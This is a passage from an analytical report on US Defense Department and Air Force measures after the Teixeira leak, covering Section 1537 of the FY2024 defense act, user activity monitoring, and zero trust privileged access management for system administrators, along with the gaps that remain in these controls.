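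The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency seems to have kept the central analytical role. The Marine Corps listed one of the agency's advisers in a 2026 programme of online workshops, as the speaker on how the department analyzes behavioral threat data at the enterprise level. The listing is weak evidence of how the department is organized, but it is consistent with the other evidence. Austin's successors may have dropped the office, or his own staff may have decided that coordination between two officials was enough. A small office could also exist under another name.

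The new arrangement has one advantage for controlling administrators. They have no authority to adjust the software that monitors them if their component's insider threat staff decide how it works. They may still have the technical means, because somebody has to install and maintain the software. The disadvantage is that a component with a weak programme no longer has a central office to catch its mistakes.

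### The Air Force's own measures

The Air Force punished people, moved work away from the unit and revised some of its procedures. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that, besides the Inspector General's investigation, the Air Force reviewed its policies on classified information.

From 7 September 2023, Air National Guard leaders disciplined 15 people for dereliction of duty or took administrative action against them. Their ranks ran from staff sergeant to colonel, according to Defense One's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations in wake of Discord leaks* (2023). Some lost their positions, and others received nonjudicial punishment, which a commander can impose without a court-martial. Colonel Sean Riley lost command of the wing. Enrique Dovalo, who commanded its intelligence group, faced administrative action over the unit's culture and its compliance with policy. The Air Force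 also permanently removed two commanders it had suspended earlier: the head of Teixeira's squadron and the head of the detachment that handled administration for Guard members on federal orders.

The Air Force took the intelligence group off its mission as soon as it identified Teixeira as the source. In December 2023, other Air Force organizations were still doing the group's work. This was the most drastic step anyone took, and it immediately left the technicians with fewer intelligence operations to support at Otis.

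Within 30 days of the leak, the entire Air Force held a security stand-down, in which personnel reviewed their compliance, attended training and answered a survey. The Department of the Air Force then announced reforms in *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure*. It had improved enforcement of need to know for electronic and printed material, issued more guidance on physical security and clarified who must report worrying behavior. When an airman changes assignments, the old and new units must now record the handover in the personnel security system.

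The handover rule is specific enough for an inspector to check, but the promise to enforce need to know is too vague. It could mean that intelligence sites on the network now deny access to maintenance staff, or that supervisors remind people of the requirement more often. The Air Force has not explained which, and it has published no later measurement of the result.

#### Searching people at the door

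In August 2024 the Air Force ordered random inspections of people entering and leaving vaults and open storage areas that hold large amounts of classified information. It reissued the order in August 2025 for up to a year. The order would have lapsed on 28 August 2026 unless the Air Force renewed it or wrote it into the manual, and no public record shows that it did either.

Installation commanders had to hold the inspections at least once a quarter and log them. They decided how long each inspection lasted and how many people to stop. The order gave examples of one or three hours, and of every third or every fifth person. Inspectors looked for forbidden devices and checked that anyone removing classified material had authorization. The Air Force recommended that inspectors search people by sight only and consult a military lawyer before going further.

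A commander could have met the minimum with one hour of checks a quarter. A building that never closes is open for about 2,190 hours a quarter. If inspectors stopped every third person, someone who walked out at a random moment would have roughly a 1 in 6,600 chance of being inspected, or about 1.5% over a hundred such trips. The chance could be even lower for a night worker, because inspectors are likely to choose busy hours. Commanders could do much more than the minimum, and the possibility of a search may deter people who do not know the odds. The order is also part of the general security manual, which leaves safeguarding SCI to rules from the director of national intelligence, so it is unclear how far the order applied to rooms like those at Otis.

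### Which orders affected administrators?

The table lists the main orders by what they control. "None published" means the Defense Department and the Air Force have released no result.

| Order and deadline | Controls | Does it change what an administrator can do? | Public record of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trim distribution lists (from April 2023) | People | No | Some people removed, number withheld |
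| Certify least privilege and remove unneeded privileged accounts (26 May 2023) | Accounts | Yes, for anyone who loses an account or some of its rights | None published |
| Certify auditing and monitoring (26 May 2023) | Accounts | No, but it may record more of what he does | None published |
| Plan to assign everyone to a security office (31 August 2023) | People | No | None published |
| Revalidate SCI access outside the intelligence community (30 September 2023) | People | Only if he loses the approval, and with it his place on the network | None published |
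| Appoint Top Secret Control Officers (immediately) | Paper and removable media | No | Still optional in the Air Force manual in 2025 |
| Phased control of access to classified data (28 August 2023) | Accounts | Possibly | Phases never published |
| Central tracking of secure rooms | Rooms | No | None published |
| Budget for detecting electronic devices (30 September 2024) | Rooms | No | None published |
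| Share continuous vetting results with commanders | People | No | Duty to share in the 2024 instruction |
| Plan a Joint Management Office (about 28 September 2023) | Accounts | No, it would have overseen monitoring | No sign that the office opened |
| Air Force discipline (from September 2023) | People | No | 15 people |
| Air Force enforcement of need to know (announced December 2023) | Accounts and paper | Possibly, as a reader | No details published |
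| Air Force door inspections (at least quarterly from August 2024) | Rooms | No | Reissued in 2025 for up to a year |

Sherman's order of 24 April is the only one that clearly addressed administrator privileges, and its scope was limited. Removing privileged accounts from people who have changed jobs is sensible, because an intruder or the former owner could use a forgotten account. But it does nothing about administrators who are still in the job. Teixeira was maintaining workstations until the week of his arrest, and if he held administrator rights over them, a reviewer would have had good reason to let him keep them.

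Least privilege could go further, since it limits each remaining account to the powers it needs. In the reported text, Sherman did not specify which powers to separate, how long an administrator should hold them or who should approve their use. A component could conclude that all its administrators needed full rights because its systems offered no smaller set, and then certify that it complied.

None of the June orders that officials described to reporters mentions privileged accounts. The orders would make it harder to misplace a document or carry a phone into a secure room, and some would make it easier to spot someone whose reading looked suspicious. An administrator who kept his job after the review had the same technical powers in July 2023 as in March, unless his component had chosen to reduce them.

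## What does the law of December 2023 require for privileged accounts?

Section 1537 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, enacted in December 2023, requires every Defense Department component to install automated controls that stop people from using privileged accounts for ordinary work, such as browsing or e-mail. Components must also fully carry out their existing monitoring and least-privilege rules and test their defenses against insiders every two years. The new controls cover only what an administrator does from a privileged account, so they would not have stopped a technician from reading intelligence through an ordinary account, as Teixeira probably did.

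The act is the annual law in which Congress sets defense policy and authorizes military spending. Negotiators from both houses filed a joint text on 6 December. The Senate passed it by 87 votes to 13 and the House by 310 to 118, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). President Biden signed it on 22 December.

### The clauses

Section 1537 takes up less than a page in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Defense Information Assurance Program*.

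Subsection (a) requires component heads to "fully implement" every existing directive, policy and programme requirement on user activity monitoring and least privilege for personnel with access to classified information and networks, expressly including contractors. It names Directive 504 and the Defense Department's own Directive 5205.16, and adds no new monitoring standards. Components already had to follow both directives, so the word "fully" suggests that some legislators doubted they were doing so.

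The law cites the 2014 version of Directive 504, along with any annex or successor to it. It therefore covers the unpublished 2016 annex on privileged users, which may be the requirement that matters most to administrators. Because the law also covers successors, officials can still tighten or loosen the duty by rewriting a directive. The Defense Department replaced Directive 5205.16 a year after the law passed.

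Subsection (b) requires components to have automated controls that detect and prohibit the use of privileged accounts for "general user activities not requiring privileged access". Because the software has to block such use, a signed promise like the one Teixeira broke is not enough, and neither is a log that reveals the use afterward. The clause applies to a component's "systems, devices, and personnel" and is not limited to classified networks, so it covers NIPRNet as well as JWICS. Congress did not define "general user activities", which leaves components some room to decide what to block.

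Subsection (c) requires each component head to test for insider threats at least once every two years, using "threat-realistic" methods, meaning those a real insider might use. The findings go to the under secretary for intelligence and security, the chief information officer, and the director of operational test and evaluation. At a base like Otis, a tester might use a technician's ordinary account to search for intelligence unrelated to the job and print it at night. Another might start with administrator rights and try to switch off the monitoring software. Such tests would be much better evidence than the self-assessments of 2023, because a tester who gets top-secret pages out of the building has found a weakness, whatever the component has certified. Good testers may be scarce, however. Section 1507 of the same act ordered a plan to ensure that the department's cyber red teams, which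 imitate attackers, have enough capacity to meet demand.

Subsection (d) required the secretary of defense to report on implementation to the armed services and intelligence committees of both houses within 180 days, by 19 June 2024.

In Section 1537, Congress set no deadline for the controls on privileged accounts and no penalty for failing to adopt them. A component that is still choosing software to restrict its administrators is slow, but it has not missed a deadline. By contrast, Section 1515 sets a target of 30 September 2027 for new boundary defenses on SIPRNet, and Section 1516 gave the department 120 days to set up a formal programme for managing identities and access.

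### What Directive 504 requires monitoring software to record

An annex to Directive 504 lists five technical capabilities, which the NITTF sets out in its bulletin on the directive:

- recording keystrokes
- capturing the full content of applications, such as e-mail, chat, and data that a user imports or exports
- capturing what is on the screen
- "file shadowing", which means following a document after somebody renames or moves it
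- attributing all of this to a specific user.

Tracing actions to a specific person is especially important for administrators because they sometimes share an account. If five technicians use the same password, a record of the account's activity doesn't show which of them took a given action.

The fifth capability in the NITTF's 2024 guide is the ability to set triggers. For example, a component could set a trigger for any maintenance account that prints more than fifty pages between midnight and 5 a.m. The guide calls for monitoring on every device that holds or accesses national security information, including computers with no network connection. It also treats monitoring as work for analysts, so installing the software without reviewing its alerts is not enough.

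Network staff keep separate records, called audit logs, under the committee's Instruction 1015. They cover many things a dishonest administrator might do, such as changing a file's owner, adding somebody to a group, giving an account more rights, using privileged access after hours or disabling the log itself. The NITTF warns that audit logs cannot adequately replace user activity monitoring because they typically lack keystrokes, screenshots and file contents. The two work best together, since a log might show that an administrator took ownership of a folder at two in the morning and the screen captures would show what he read there.

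According to the guide, the organization that controls a classified network and has enough administrative rights to install the software must do so. If it runs the network for other agencies, it must monitor on their behalf and agree in writing how to share the results. An agency that only carries traffic between other organizations' networks does not have this duty, and the guide says mistakes about this are common. JWICS seems open to the same confusion because the DIA operates the network while bases maintain their own terminals, so each could assume the other is monitoring.

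Section 1537 makes no exception for special access programmes or sensitive mission systems. Some agencies have had difficulty deploying the software on these systems and have added local auditing to partly make up for this.

Directive 504 describes what the software must be able to do, while Directive 5205.16 made particular officials responsible for monitoring. The instruction that replaced Directive 5205.16 in December 2024 lets components set their own priorities for monitoring unclassified systems. They can't do this for privileged accounts, because subsection (b) also applies to unclassified systems.

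### Which kinds of reading does the law stop?

An administrator at an air base might have both an ordinary and a privileged account on JWICS. Subsection (b) prohibits him from using the privileged account to open intelligence reports in a web browser, because reading a web page does not require administrator rights. The component's software must block this use. The component could remove browsers and e-mail from its servers, refuse connections from privileged accounts to websites, or let those accounts log in only on machines reserved for administration.

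The administrator can then log out and open the same reports from his ordinary account, to which subsection (b) does not apply.

Separating accounts is still worthwhile, mainly as a defense against outsiders. If an administrator opens a malicious attachment from a privileged account, the attacker's program may run with administrator rights and take over the server. From an ordinary account, the same program can usually do much less. Separation also helps investigators, because a report on the screen of a privileged account looks suspicious once administrators no longer use those accounts to browse.

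#### Reading during maintenance

The same administrator might have to restore a damaged folder of reports from a backup. He might open a few files to check that the restoration worked, then read one to the end because it interests him. His ordinary account cannot open the folder, so the check requires privileged access, which the most natural reading of subsection (b) allows. A lawyer could argue that reading a report out of curiosity is a general user activity from any account. But the law calls for automated controls, and software can detect a web browser much more easily than it can detect why someone opened a file, because a technical check and idle reading look the same for the first few seconds.

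Subsection (a) has to deal with this case. Under least privilege, the component could give him a role that restores files without displaying them, and have an analyst who needs the reports check the restored files. If its systems offer no such role, it must rely on monitoring. Screen captures would show that he kept one report open for ten minutes, and a trigger could alert somebody if the component had written one. Under zero trust, the component would grant his rights only for the length of the repair, which would give him less time to read the reports but would not prevent him from reading them.

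#### Using one account to help the other

A more determined insider could use his privileged account to add his ordinary account to the group that may read the folder, then read everything in it from the ordinary account. The automated control would have no grounds to block either step, because managing groups requires privileged access and subsection (b) does not restrict the ordinary account. The group change should appear in the audit log, but administrators change groups often, so a reviewer could easily miss it.

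This looks like the most serious weakness in the clause. To fix it, a component would need to stop administrators from changing their own access or require someone else to approve the change.

### The stricter version in the Senate

The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed a much more detailed text in Section 1621 of the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), which it reported in July. Section 1621 is almost certainly the source of Section 1537, because the two share so much wording. The title of Section 1621 referred to administrators "and other privileged users", but the final title mentions only "certain personnel".

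| Subject | Senate bill, July 2023 | Law, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Activities to monitor | 14 listed kinds | Whatever the existing rules require |
| Ordinary work from privileged accounts | Prohibit | Detect and prohibit |
| Data transfers by privileged users | Two-person control | No provision |
| Alerts | Standard triggers, with approval needed for anything weaker | No provision |
| Insider tests | Every two years | Every two years, with results also going to the chief information officer |
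| Report to Congress | Within 180 days | Within 180 days |

The Senate's list of activities included printing at unusual volumes and times, copying files to removable media, attempts to clear event logs, and research into disabling the monitoring software. The last item was administrative actions by privileged users, including viewing documents, copying and pasting, and copying files to new locations. That item would have expressly covered an administrator who stops to read a report while restoring a backup. Directive 504's screen capture should still record him, but each component can decide whether to set an alert for that kind of viewing.

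The enacted law also dropped two-person control, which was a bigger loss. The bill's wording is clumsy, but the provision seems to have been meant to prevent a privileged user from transferring data out of a classified network, or onto removable media, without a second person. It was the only item in the bill aimed at stopping an administrator from taking data away, and it applied equally to intelligence reports and all other files. The enacted section leaves such transfers to the existing directives.

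Negotiators may have preferred to keep technical detail in directives, which officials can update more easily and need not publish. They may also have expected standard triggers anyway, since Sherman had promised a minimum set in April 2023.

### Was Section 1537 a response to the leak?

The timing suggests that the monitoring provision was at least partly a response to the leak. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its bill on 22 June 2023, ten weeks after Teixeira's arrest. But neither the Senate text nor the enacted section mentions him or the leak. The committee's summary of the bill, *National Defense Authorization Act Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), lists the main cybersecurity measures, including the plan for red teams, but not the monitoring provision. Federal News Network's *Countdown to shutdown* does connect a different part of the defense bill, a review of whether agencies need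 all the clearances they issue, with lawmakers' concerns after Teixeira's arrest.

The Senate text only partly fits Teixeira's case. The item on print jobs at odd hours recalls the night shift at Otis. Two-person control and the items on removable media are better suited to an administrator who copies files electronically, while Teixeira took paper. The leak probably contributed to the provision, but much of it looks like a general list of precautions against insiders.

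### What is known about compliance

On 5 June 2024, two weeks before the implementation report was due, Connolly (2024), a member of the House, drafted *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–36*, which would add a requirement for another report to the following year's defense bill. The new report would cover how the department was implementing and enforcing Section 1537, the status of monitoring on NIPRNet, how much money had been available for it in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, and how the department's programmes might deviate from the national standards and the two directives.

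The amendment suggests that Representative Gerry Connolly of Virginia, who offered it, did not expect the report already due to answer his questions, particularly about NIPRNet. The under secretary's office had issued its memorandum on standing down the NIPRNet monitoring programme less than a year earlier. Connolly would have sent the answers to the appropriations committees, which Section 1537 leaves out, so he may have been asking what had happened to the money. The amendment does not show that the department had missed its deadline.

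Halting the NIPRNet programme did not necessarily break the law. The national minimum standards require monitoring only on classified networks, though the NITTF recommends extending it to unclassified ones. But the NITTF also reads Directive 504 as covering unclassified systems that hold information about weapons or military operations. If any such systems relied on the programme and had no replacement, the components running them would have had trouble showing that they had fully implemented the directive.

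Connolly's proposal may have failed. The U.S. Code notes that contain Section 1537 also include two provisions of the December 2024 defense act, on data formats and biometric data, and neither requires a report on monitoring. This is weak evidence, because the Code's editors could have put such a requirement elsewhere or left it out. The same notes record no amendment to Section 1537 in its first year.

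Each component should have finished its first insider test by 22 December 2025, counting from the day Biden signed the act. Three Pentagon offices should therefore have findings on how well components detect and stop insiders, but Section 1537 does not require the offices to publish them.

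## How would zero trust limit administrators?

The Defense Department's Zero Trust Strategy would limit administrators much more than anything officials ordered after the leak. It dates from October 2022, nearly six months before Teixeira's arrest, so it was not a response to the leak. Under the strategy, administrators should have no permanent power over the systems they manage. They request the rights a task needs and get them only for a limited time. Components have until 30 September 2027 to make most of these changes on unclassified and secret networks. The department has published no deadline for top-secret networks such as JWICS, from which Teixeira took his reports.

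### A plan to stop foreign hackers

Congress ordered the zero trust strategy in the defense act for fiscal year 2022, which became law in December 2021. According to the Defense Department's inspector general, the act required the chief information officer and the commander of US Cyber Command to develop the strategy, along with principles and an architecture, for the department's whole information network, including classified networks and weapon systems. In January 2022 the department set up an office under the chief information officer to run the programme.

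In the strategy, the Defense Department (2022) worried mostly about foreign hackers, especially China's, who "often breach the Department's defensive perimeter and roam freely" inside. The older design concentrated most defenses at that perimeter. A hacker who got past it with an administrator's password could do whatever the administrator could, at any hour, until somebody noticed.

Some defenses against hackers do little about a dishonest administrator. A system that requires a smart card and a recognized computer will usually stop a thief who has only the password, but the administrator has both the card and the computer. Limiting what the account can do helps against both the thief and the administrator.

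The strategy divides the work into seven pillars: users, devices, applications and workloads, data, network and environment, automation and orchestration, and visibility and analytics. The pillars contain 45 capabilities, which are divided into 152 activities. Activities are numbered by pillar and capability, so 1.4.2 is the second activity in capability 1.4, privileged access management (PAM), in the users pillar.

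The NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) counts 91 activities at Target level, which is due by the end of fiscal year 2027, and the other 61 at Advanced level. In *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (2025), Resnick, who directs the office that runs the programme, gave fiscal year 2032 as the date for Advanced level on unclassified and secret information systems.

### Ten activities that affect administrators

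The table condenses the Defense Department's 2025 text of the activities that bear most directly on privileged users.

| Activity | What components must do | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.1 | Identify all privileged users and the applications that keep their own accounts | Target |
| 1.2.2 | Give administrators temporary, narrow rights in "all possible applications" | Target |
| 1.4.1 | Install a PAM system, connect the easy applications and list those that cannot use it | Target |
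| 1.4.2 | Move the remaining privileged work to the PAM system, and manage exceptions | Target |
| 1.4.3 | Automate the approval and denial of requests for privileged access | Advanced |
| 1.4.4 | Use analysis of users' behavior in those decisions | Advanced |
| 1.6.1 | Install user activity monitoring and behavior analytics | Target |
| 1.6.2 | Use the results when granting temporary rights over critical services | Advanced |
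| 1.6.3 | Do the same for all monitored services | Advanced |
| 1.7.1 | Deny access by default, review privileged users and remove access they do not need | Target |

In its 2025 text, the department also specified who must carry out each Target-level activity. All six activities in the table are assigned to the components, so the programme depends on the same scattered organizations as the 2023 orders did.

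#### Finding the administrators

Activity 1.1.1 requires a component to identify its administrators, since it cannot restrict those it does not know about, and to connect its list of users to the process for people who join, change jobs or leave. In April 2023, Sherman had components certify by a single date that they had removed privileged accounts from people who no longer needed them. A list that is updated whenever somebody leaves should stay accurate for longer than that certification.

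The NSA's guidance on user accounts gives the example of a component that checks its inventory and finds accounts of former contractors and employees that are still active. The component adopts a policy of disabling any account that is not on the approved list. Soon afterwards, an attacker tries credentials stolen from a contractor who has just left, and the network rejects them.

Such checks are easier and faster when the approvals are electronic, because software can compare live accounts with approved requests. In February 2026 the department's chief information officer announced, in *Automated Workflow for System Access* (2026), that an automated process was replacing DD Form 2875, the paper form for requesting an account.

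#### What a PAM system does

A PAM system stores the passwords and keys of powerful accounts in a vault. Many products also have a gateway through which administrators reach the machines. An administrator proves his identity to the PAM system and asks for access. If the request succeeds, the system either gives him temporary use of an account or opens a session for him without showing him the password. Many products change the password when he finishes, so old copies no longer work.

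Most servers come with a built-in account that can do anything, and technicians sometimes share its password. Activity 1.4.1 puts these accounts and components' emergency accounts under the control of the PAM system in every application that supports it. Each technician then borrows the account under his own name, so the records show who had it and when.

Components start with the applications that connect easily to the PAM system. In activity 1.4.2, they turn to the difficult ones, aiming to move all privileged work to the system. An application that still cannot connect needs an exception, and the component is supposed to replace or retire it eventually.

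Buying a PAM system does not by itself reduce anyone's rights. A component could put every administrator's existing account in the vault and let each administrator check out his own every morning. The component would have better records and safer passwords, but each administrator would still have full control of his servers all day.

#### Just in time and just enough

Just-in-time administration (JIT) limits how long an administrator has rights, and just-enough administration (JEA) limits what the administrator can do with them. A component needs both because an administrator with unlimited rights can copy a great many files in an hour, and anyone who takes over an account with permanent rights can use them at any time, even if those rights are narrow.

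The department's list mentions temporary rights at both Target and Advanced levels, which leaves some doubt about when they are due. Activity 1.2.2, at Target level, requires JIT and JEA for administrators in all possible applications. Activity 1.4.3, at Advanced level, requires access through PAM tools to follow the same method. A component could therefore argue that temporary rights can wait until 2032.

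That argument looks weak. The more natural reading is that administrators should have temporary, narrow rights by 2027 wherever the software allows it, with people approving requests if necessary, and that the later activity adds automatic approval. The NSA seems to agree, since it lists just-in-time access among the tasks for activity 1.4.2 and advises components whose PAM product cannot provide JIT and JEA to get one that can.

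The word "possible" is a bigger loophole because the department does not define it. Under Activity 1.7.1, components likewise remove permanent privileged accounts, or reduce their permissions, only "where possible". A component can therefore reach Target level while keeping some permanent administrators. The number of permanent privileged accounts left in late 2027 would be a better measure of the programme than the number of components that had bought a PAM system.

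The Defense Department also gave each activity a notional duration, apparently in months. The two Target-level PAM activities take 12.4 and 14.4 months, and the second follows the first, so a component that kept to these estimates would have had to start by early July 2025 to finish on time. Temporary rights for administrators take 22.1 months and follow an inventory of users that takes 25.9, so that work would have had to start by October 2023. These are planning figures, and a component can work faster or overlap the steps, but one that began in 2026 would have to finish much faster than the department estimated.

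#### Monitoring that affects access

Activity 1.6.1 requires components to install user activity monitoring together with behavior analytics, software that learns what each user normally does and flags departures from it. Components have long had to monitor users on classified networks, but they set their own priorities on unclassified ones. The activity makes no exception for unclassified networks, so a component that has decided not to monitor them may have to reconsider.

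At the Target level, components must install these tools and connect them to the system that verifies users' identities. At the Advanced level, the tools' results also help decide whether a user gets administrator rights. If an administrator had spent the evening opening files unrelated to his work, the PAM system might refuse his next request.

Emergency work also looks unusual. An administrator who comes in to repair a failed server at 3 a.m. may never have worked at that hour or requested the rights the repair requires. A component that lets software refuse requests will need someone on duty who can overrule the software.

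#### Denying access by default

Teixeira would probably have noticed activity 1.7.1 more than any of the others. It requires applications to deny access by default and give users only the functions and data that their role or other attributes entitle them to. An intelligence site that worked this way could have turned away a technician whose role was to maintain workstations, whatever his clearance. Capability 4.7, in the data pillar, similarly aims to keep groups of users out of each other's data even when it all has the same classification.

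Someone still has to choose which roles can open each site. If a site's owner admits everyone with the role "JWICS user", a technician with that role can read as much as before, even though the site denies access by default. A narrower list of roles could shut out analysts, and the department promised in 2023 to avoid that kind of overcorrection.

### Patching a server, from request to expiry

Suppose a technician at an air base has to install a security patch on a SIPRNet server that stores secret reports. If she has a standing administrator account, she can log in and install the patch without anyone's permission. She has the same power over the server before and after the job.

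With a PAM system and temporary rights, the job might go like this:

1. She logs in with her ordinary account, which has no rights over the server. She asks the PAM system for permission to patch it between 8 and 10 p.m. and gives the number of the maintenance order.
2. Her supervisor, or somebody else the component has chosen, checks the order and approves the request. At Advanced level, software could approve it after comparing it with her earlier ones.
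3. The PAM system checks her smart card and her computer, then opens a session on the server with a temporary credential. Her role lets her install approved patches, read the update log and restart the server. She cannot open the report folders, change the membership of groups or turn off the monitoring.
4. The PAM system records the session and sends a copy to the security team's log system, where she cannot alter it. It may also ask her to prove her identity again partway through.
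5. At 10 p.m. the credential expires and the session closes. If the patch has failed, she has to ask for more time, and that request goes into the records as well.

The NSA describes a similar case, in which an administrator requests access to a critical database for routine maintenance. Software compares the request with past patterns and grants temporary access. Later, someone uses another privileged account to request sensitive resources at an unusual time from an unapproved device. The PAM system blocks the request and alerts the security analysts, who find that an attacker has taken over the account.

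If the technician patches the server for two hours a month, a standing account gives her administrator access for about 720 hours. The temporary credential removes more than 99% of that time. This greatly reduces the opportunity for a thief who steals her password at a random moment, but it limits the technician much less, because she knows when her two hours are and can plan around them. The narrow role and the recording are more useful than the expiry for guarding against misuse by her.

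The benefit also depends on the time limit, which the NSA leaves to each component. A component could grant rights for two hours or for thirty days. A thirty-day grant that a supervisor renews every month gives an administrator nearly the same access as a standing account.

#### Why patching is hard to restrict

The role in the third step is hard to build because installing a patch usually means running a program with full rights over the machine. If the technician can choose the program, she can choose one that opens the report folders or creates a new administrator account, so a role that lets her install anything hardly restricts her.

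The component therefore has to limit the role to installing patches that somebody else has approved, from a source the administrator cannot change. Other parts of the Defense Department's strategy would help, including approved repositories and update channels for software, tools that control which applications can run, and tools that detect changes to important files. A component that completed the PAM activities but neglected these would limit its administrators less than one would expect from its records.

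Some repairs do not fit any narrow role. When a server will not start and nobody knows why, the technician may need to look at almost everything on it. Components will probably keep a role with full rights for such cases. They could require a second approver and set a shorter time limit for that role, but technicians who find the narrow roles inconvenient will still have a reason to request it.

### What the design prevents

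Temporary administrator rights protect well against the misuse of forgotten and stolen accounts. A technician who has changed jobs may still have an ordinary account that the component should have closed, but that account no longer gives her control of a server. An attacker who steals her password has to request those rights in her name, and a person or an automated check can reject the request.

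The zero trust activities could also close the most serious gap in Section 1537, which does not stop an administrator from using his privileged account to give his ordinary account more access. With just-enough administration, an administrator can be allowed to patch a server without being allowed to manage groups. A component could give group management to a separate role and require another person to approve each change. The activities do not specify this arrangement, so closing the gap depends on how each component designs its roles.

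Finally, the records are better evidence than the logs of a shared account. Investigators could see which administrator asked for access, what reason she gave, who approved the request and what she did. If the maintenance order she cited did not exist, they would know that the approver had not checked for it.

### What it leaves open

#### Misuse in an approved session

An administrator who gets access for a genuine task can also use it for something else, such as reading the reports he is restoring. The privileged access management system will already have verified his identity, device and reason for access. Zero trust can reduce the number of files he can open and record what he does with them, but it cannot determine his intent.

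Session recordings deter an administrator only if he expects somebody to review them. A component with fifty administrators who each spend two hours a day in privileged sessions would produce a hundred hours of recordings daily. Nobody will watch it all, so the component has to rely on alerts and samples. Alerts for large transfers or attempts to open report folders would catch some misuse, but slow reading that resembles an administrator's assigned work would be harder to detect.

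Approvers are another weak point. A supervisor who receives twenty requests a day from people he trusts may approve them without reading them. Approval is also hard to arrange at a place like Otis, where a three-person crew worked alone at night. Someone elsewhere must be awake to consider requests, the crew must approve its own, or the component must allow automatic approval for routine work.

#### Software that cannot use the PAM system

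Old or specialized applications may have a fixed administrator account that no PAM system can manage. The NSA advises components to identify and document these applications, assess the risk, and propose other protections, such as extra monitoring. Officials then approve or reject an exception for each application and periodically reconsider the exceptions they approved.

This procedure is reasonable because the alternative may be to switch off a system that a unit needs. But the component can assess its own risk, and neither the NSA nor the department limits the number of exceptions or how long they can last. A component short of money could keep renewing them, leaving permanent administrators on its most outdated systems, which are often the least secure in other ways.

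Emergency access creates a similar problem. If the PAM system fails, administrators need another way into the servers, if only to repair it. A component might keep one powerful password in a sealed envelope in a safe. That can work if somebody checks the seal and changes the password after each use.

#### The people who run the PAM system

A privileged access management (PAM) system moves power from many administrators to the few who run it. Unless the DoD component prevents it, one of them could create a role with full rights, assign it to himself, approve his own request and delete the recording of his session. An outside attacker who took over the system could get access to everything it protects. A successful attack would be rarer than one on an ordinary server but much worse.

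The NSA recommends separating duties so that the people who administer the PAM system do not also control its monitoring and audit functions. Each job should require its own credentials. A dishonest administrator would then need a colleague's help to hide what he had done. Separating duties is easier for a large agency than for a small unit, where the same two people may run everything and fill in for each other during holidays.

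Administrators who control the PAM system's server, the backup of its vault or the central directory it relies on may be able to bypass it. The component should put them under the same controls, but it will eventually reach someone whose power can be limited only by trust, a second person's presence or a locked door.

### The orders behind the 2027 deadline

The Defense Department's 2025 list of zero trust activities replaced one from January 2023. It clarified the Target-level activities, left the Advanced ones for a later revision, and kept the end of fiscal year 2027 as the "mandated deadline" for Target level.

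The department followed with a formal order, "Implementing the DoD Zero Trust Strategy", on 17 July 2025. *Directive-Type Memorandums*, the department's list of temporary policy orders, shows that officials amended the order that September and that it was due to expire on 17 July 2026. It is unclear from the public record whether officials have since extended or replaced it. An extension would not be unusual, because the same list includes a memorandum from July 2013 that was still in force in spring 2026 after six changes.

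A new version of the strategy, which would cover systems beyond ordinary information technology, is late. In September 2025 Resnick expected it by December or January, MeriTalk reported. By December he was estimating March 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025). No public record shows that the department had released it by early December 2026, so the 2022 strategy appears to remain current.

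The deadline had not moved as of 3 December 2026, when Bernstein (2026), in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust*, reported on a breach of an Air Force cloud platform. But some of the systems that zero trust depends on are unfinished. In November, Mitchell (2026), in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*, reported that DISA was looking for a company to build a prototype of a department-wide identity and access management system, which the agency called the "critical first layer" of its zero trust design. Components can install PAM systems without it but will have to connect them to it later.

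### Who sets the rules for SIPRNet and JWICS?

SIPRNet and JWICS carry classified information, so both are national security systems. The Defense Department (2022) stated in a footnote to the strategy that the National Manager for these systems, rather than the department, sets their zero trust guidance. A presidential directive of July 1990 gives that role to the director of the National Security Agency.

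The NSA is part of the Defense Department, but its director, as National Manager, has responsibilities for national security systems across the government, including those of civilian agencies. A single authority makes sense for networks that exchange secrets, since a weak system in one agency can expose another agency's reports.

The footnote concerns who decides the detailed requirements for classified networks, and does not exempt those networks from the strategy. The department said the strategy applies to all components, including those that own national security systems, and gave SIPRNet as an example of a network in scope. The strategy also mentions "numerous memoranda" in which the National Manager had already directed the owners of national security systems to move to zero trust.

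In January 2026 the NSA published its own implementation guidelines, partly in its role as National Manager. They consist of the primer and three sets of instructions for the 91 Target-level activities. The first set covers 14 activities, including Activity 1.1.1, in which components gather information about their users, devices and software. The second covers 36 foundational activities, including the initial PAM activity. The third covers 41 activities that begin to connect the main tools, and it includes the second PAM activity and temporary rights for administrators.

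The NSA wrote these guidelines for the department, its contractors and the owners of national security systems, and it took the activities from the department's own framework. A component that runs both NIPRNet and SIPRNet servers can therefore follow the same instructions for each, despite the divided authority.

The NSA, however, describes its guidelines as neither prescriptive nor mandatory and expects components to adapt them. It has not written comparable guidelines for the Advanced level and has said only that it may do so later. Components that want to automate approvals or use behavior analytics in them have to work from the department's short descriptions.

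#### The secret network

The department sets the deadline for SIPRNet, while detailed advice comes from the NSA. Resnick's December 2025 slides give the end of fiscal year 2027 as the date for reaching Target level on all the department's unclassified and secret networks. SIPRNet administrators should therefore expect a PAM system and temporary rights by then, wherever their components find them possible. The footnote suggests that if the National Manager issued a stricter requirement, components would have to follow it on SIPRNet even if the department's own list stayed the same.

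#### The top-secret network

JWICS has no comparable public schedule. Resnick's slides list dates for unclassified and secret systems at both levels but do not mention top-secret ones. The strategy names NIPRNet and SIPRNet as networks in scope, but only as examples, and Congress had asked for a strategy that covered classified networks in general.

The lack of a public schedule for JWICS could have an innocent explanation. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which operates the network, or the Office of the Director of National Intelligence could have an unpublished schedule. JWICS administrators may also already work under tighter limits than those on SIPRNet, but an outsider would have no way to know.

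The National Manager has directed the owners of national security systems to adopt zero trust and has offered guidelines they may adapt. No published order sets a date by which JWICS administrators must lose their permanent rights. A technician who maintains JWICS workstations at an air base could therefore still have those rights on 1 October 2027 without any component having missed a published deadline.

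## Is there evidence that the limits on administrators work?

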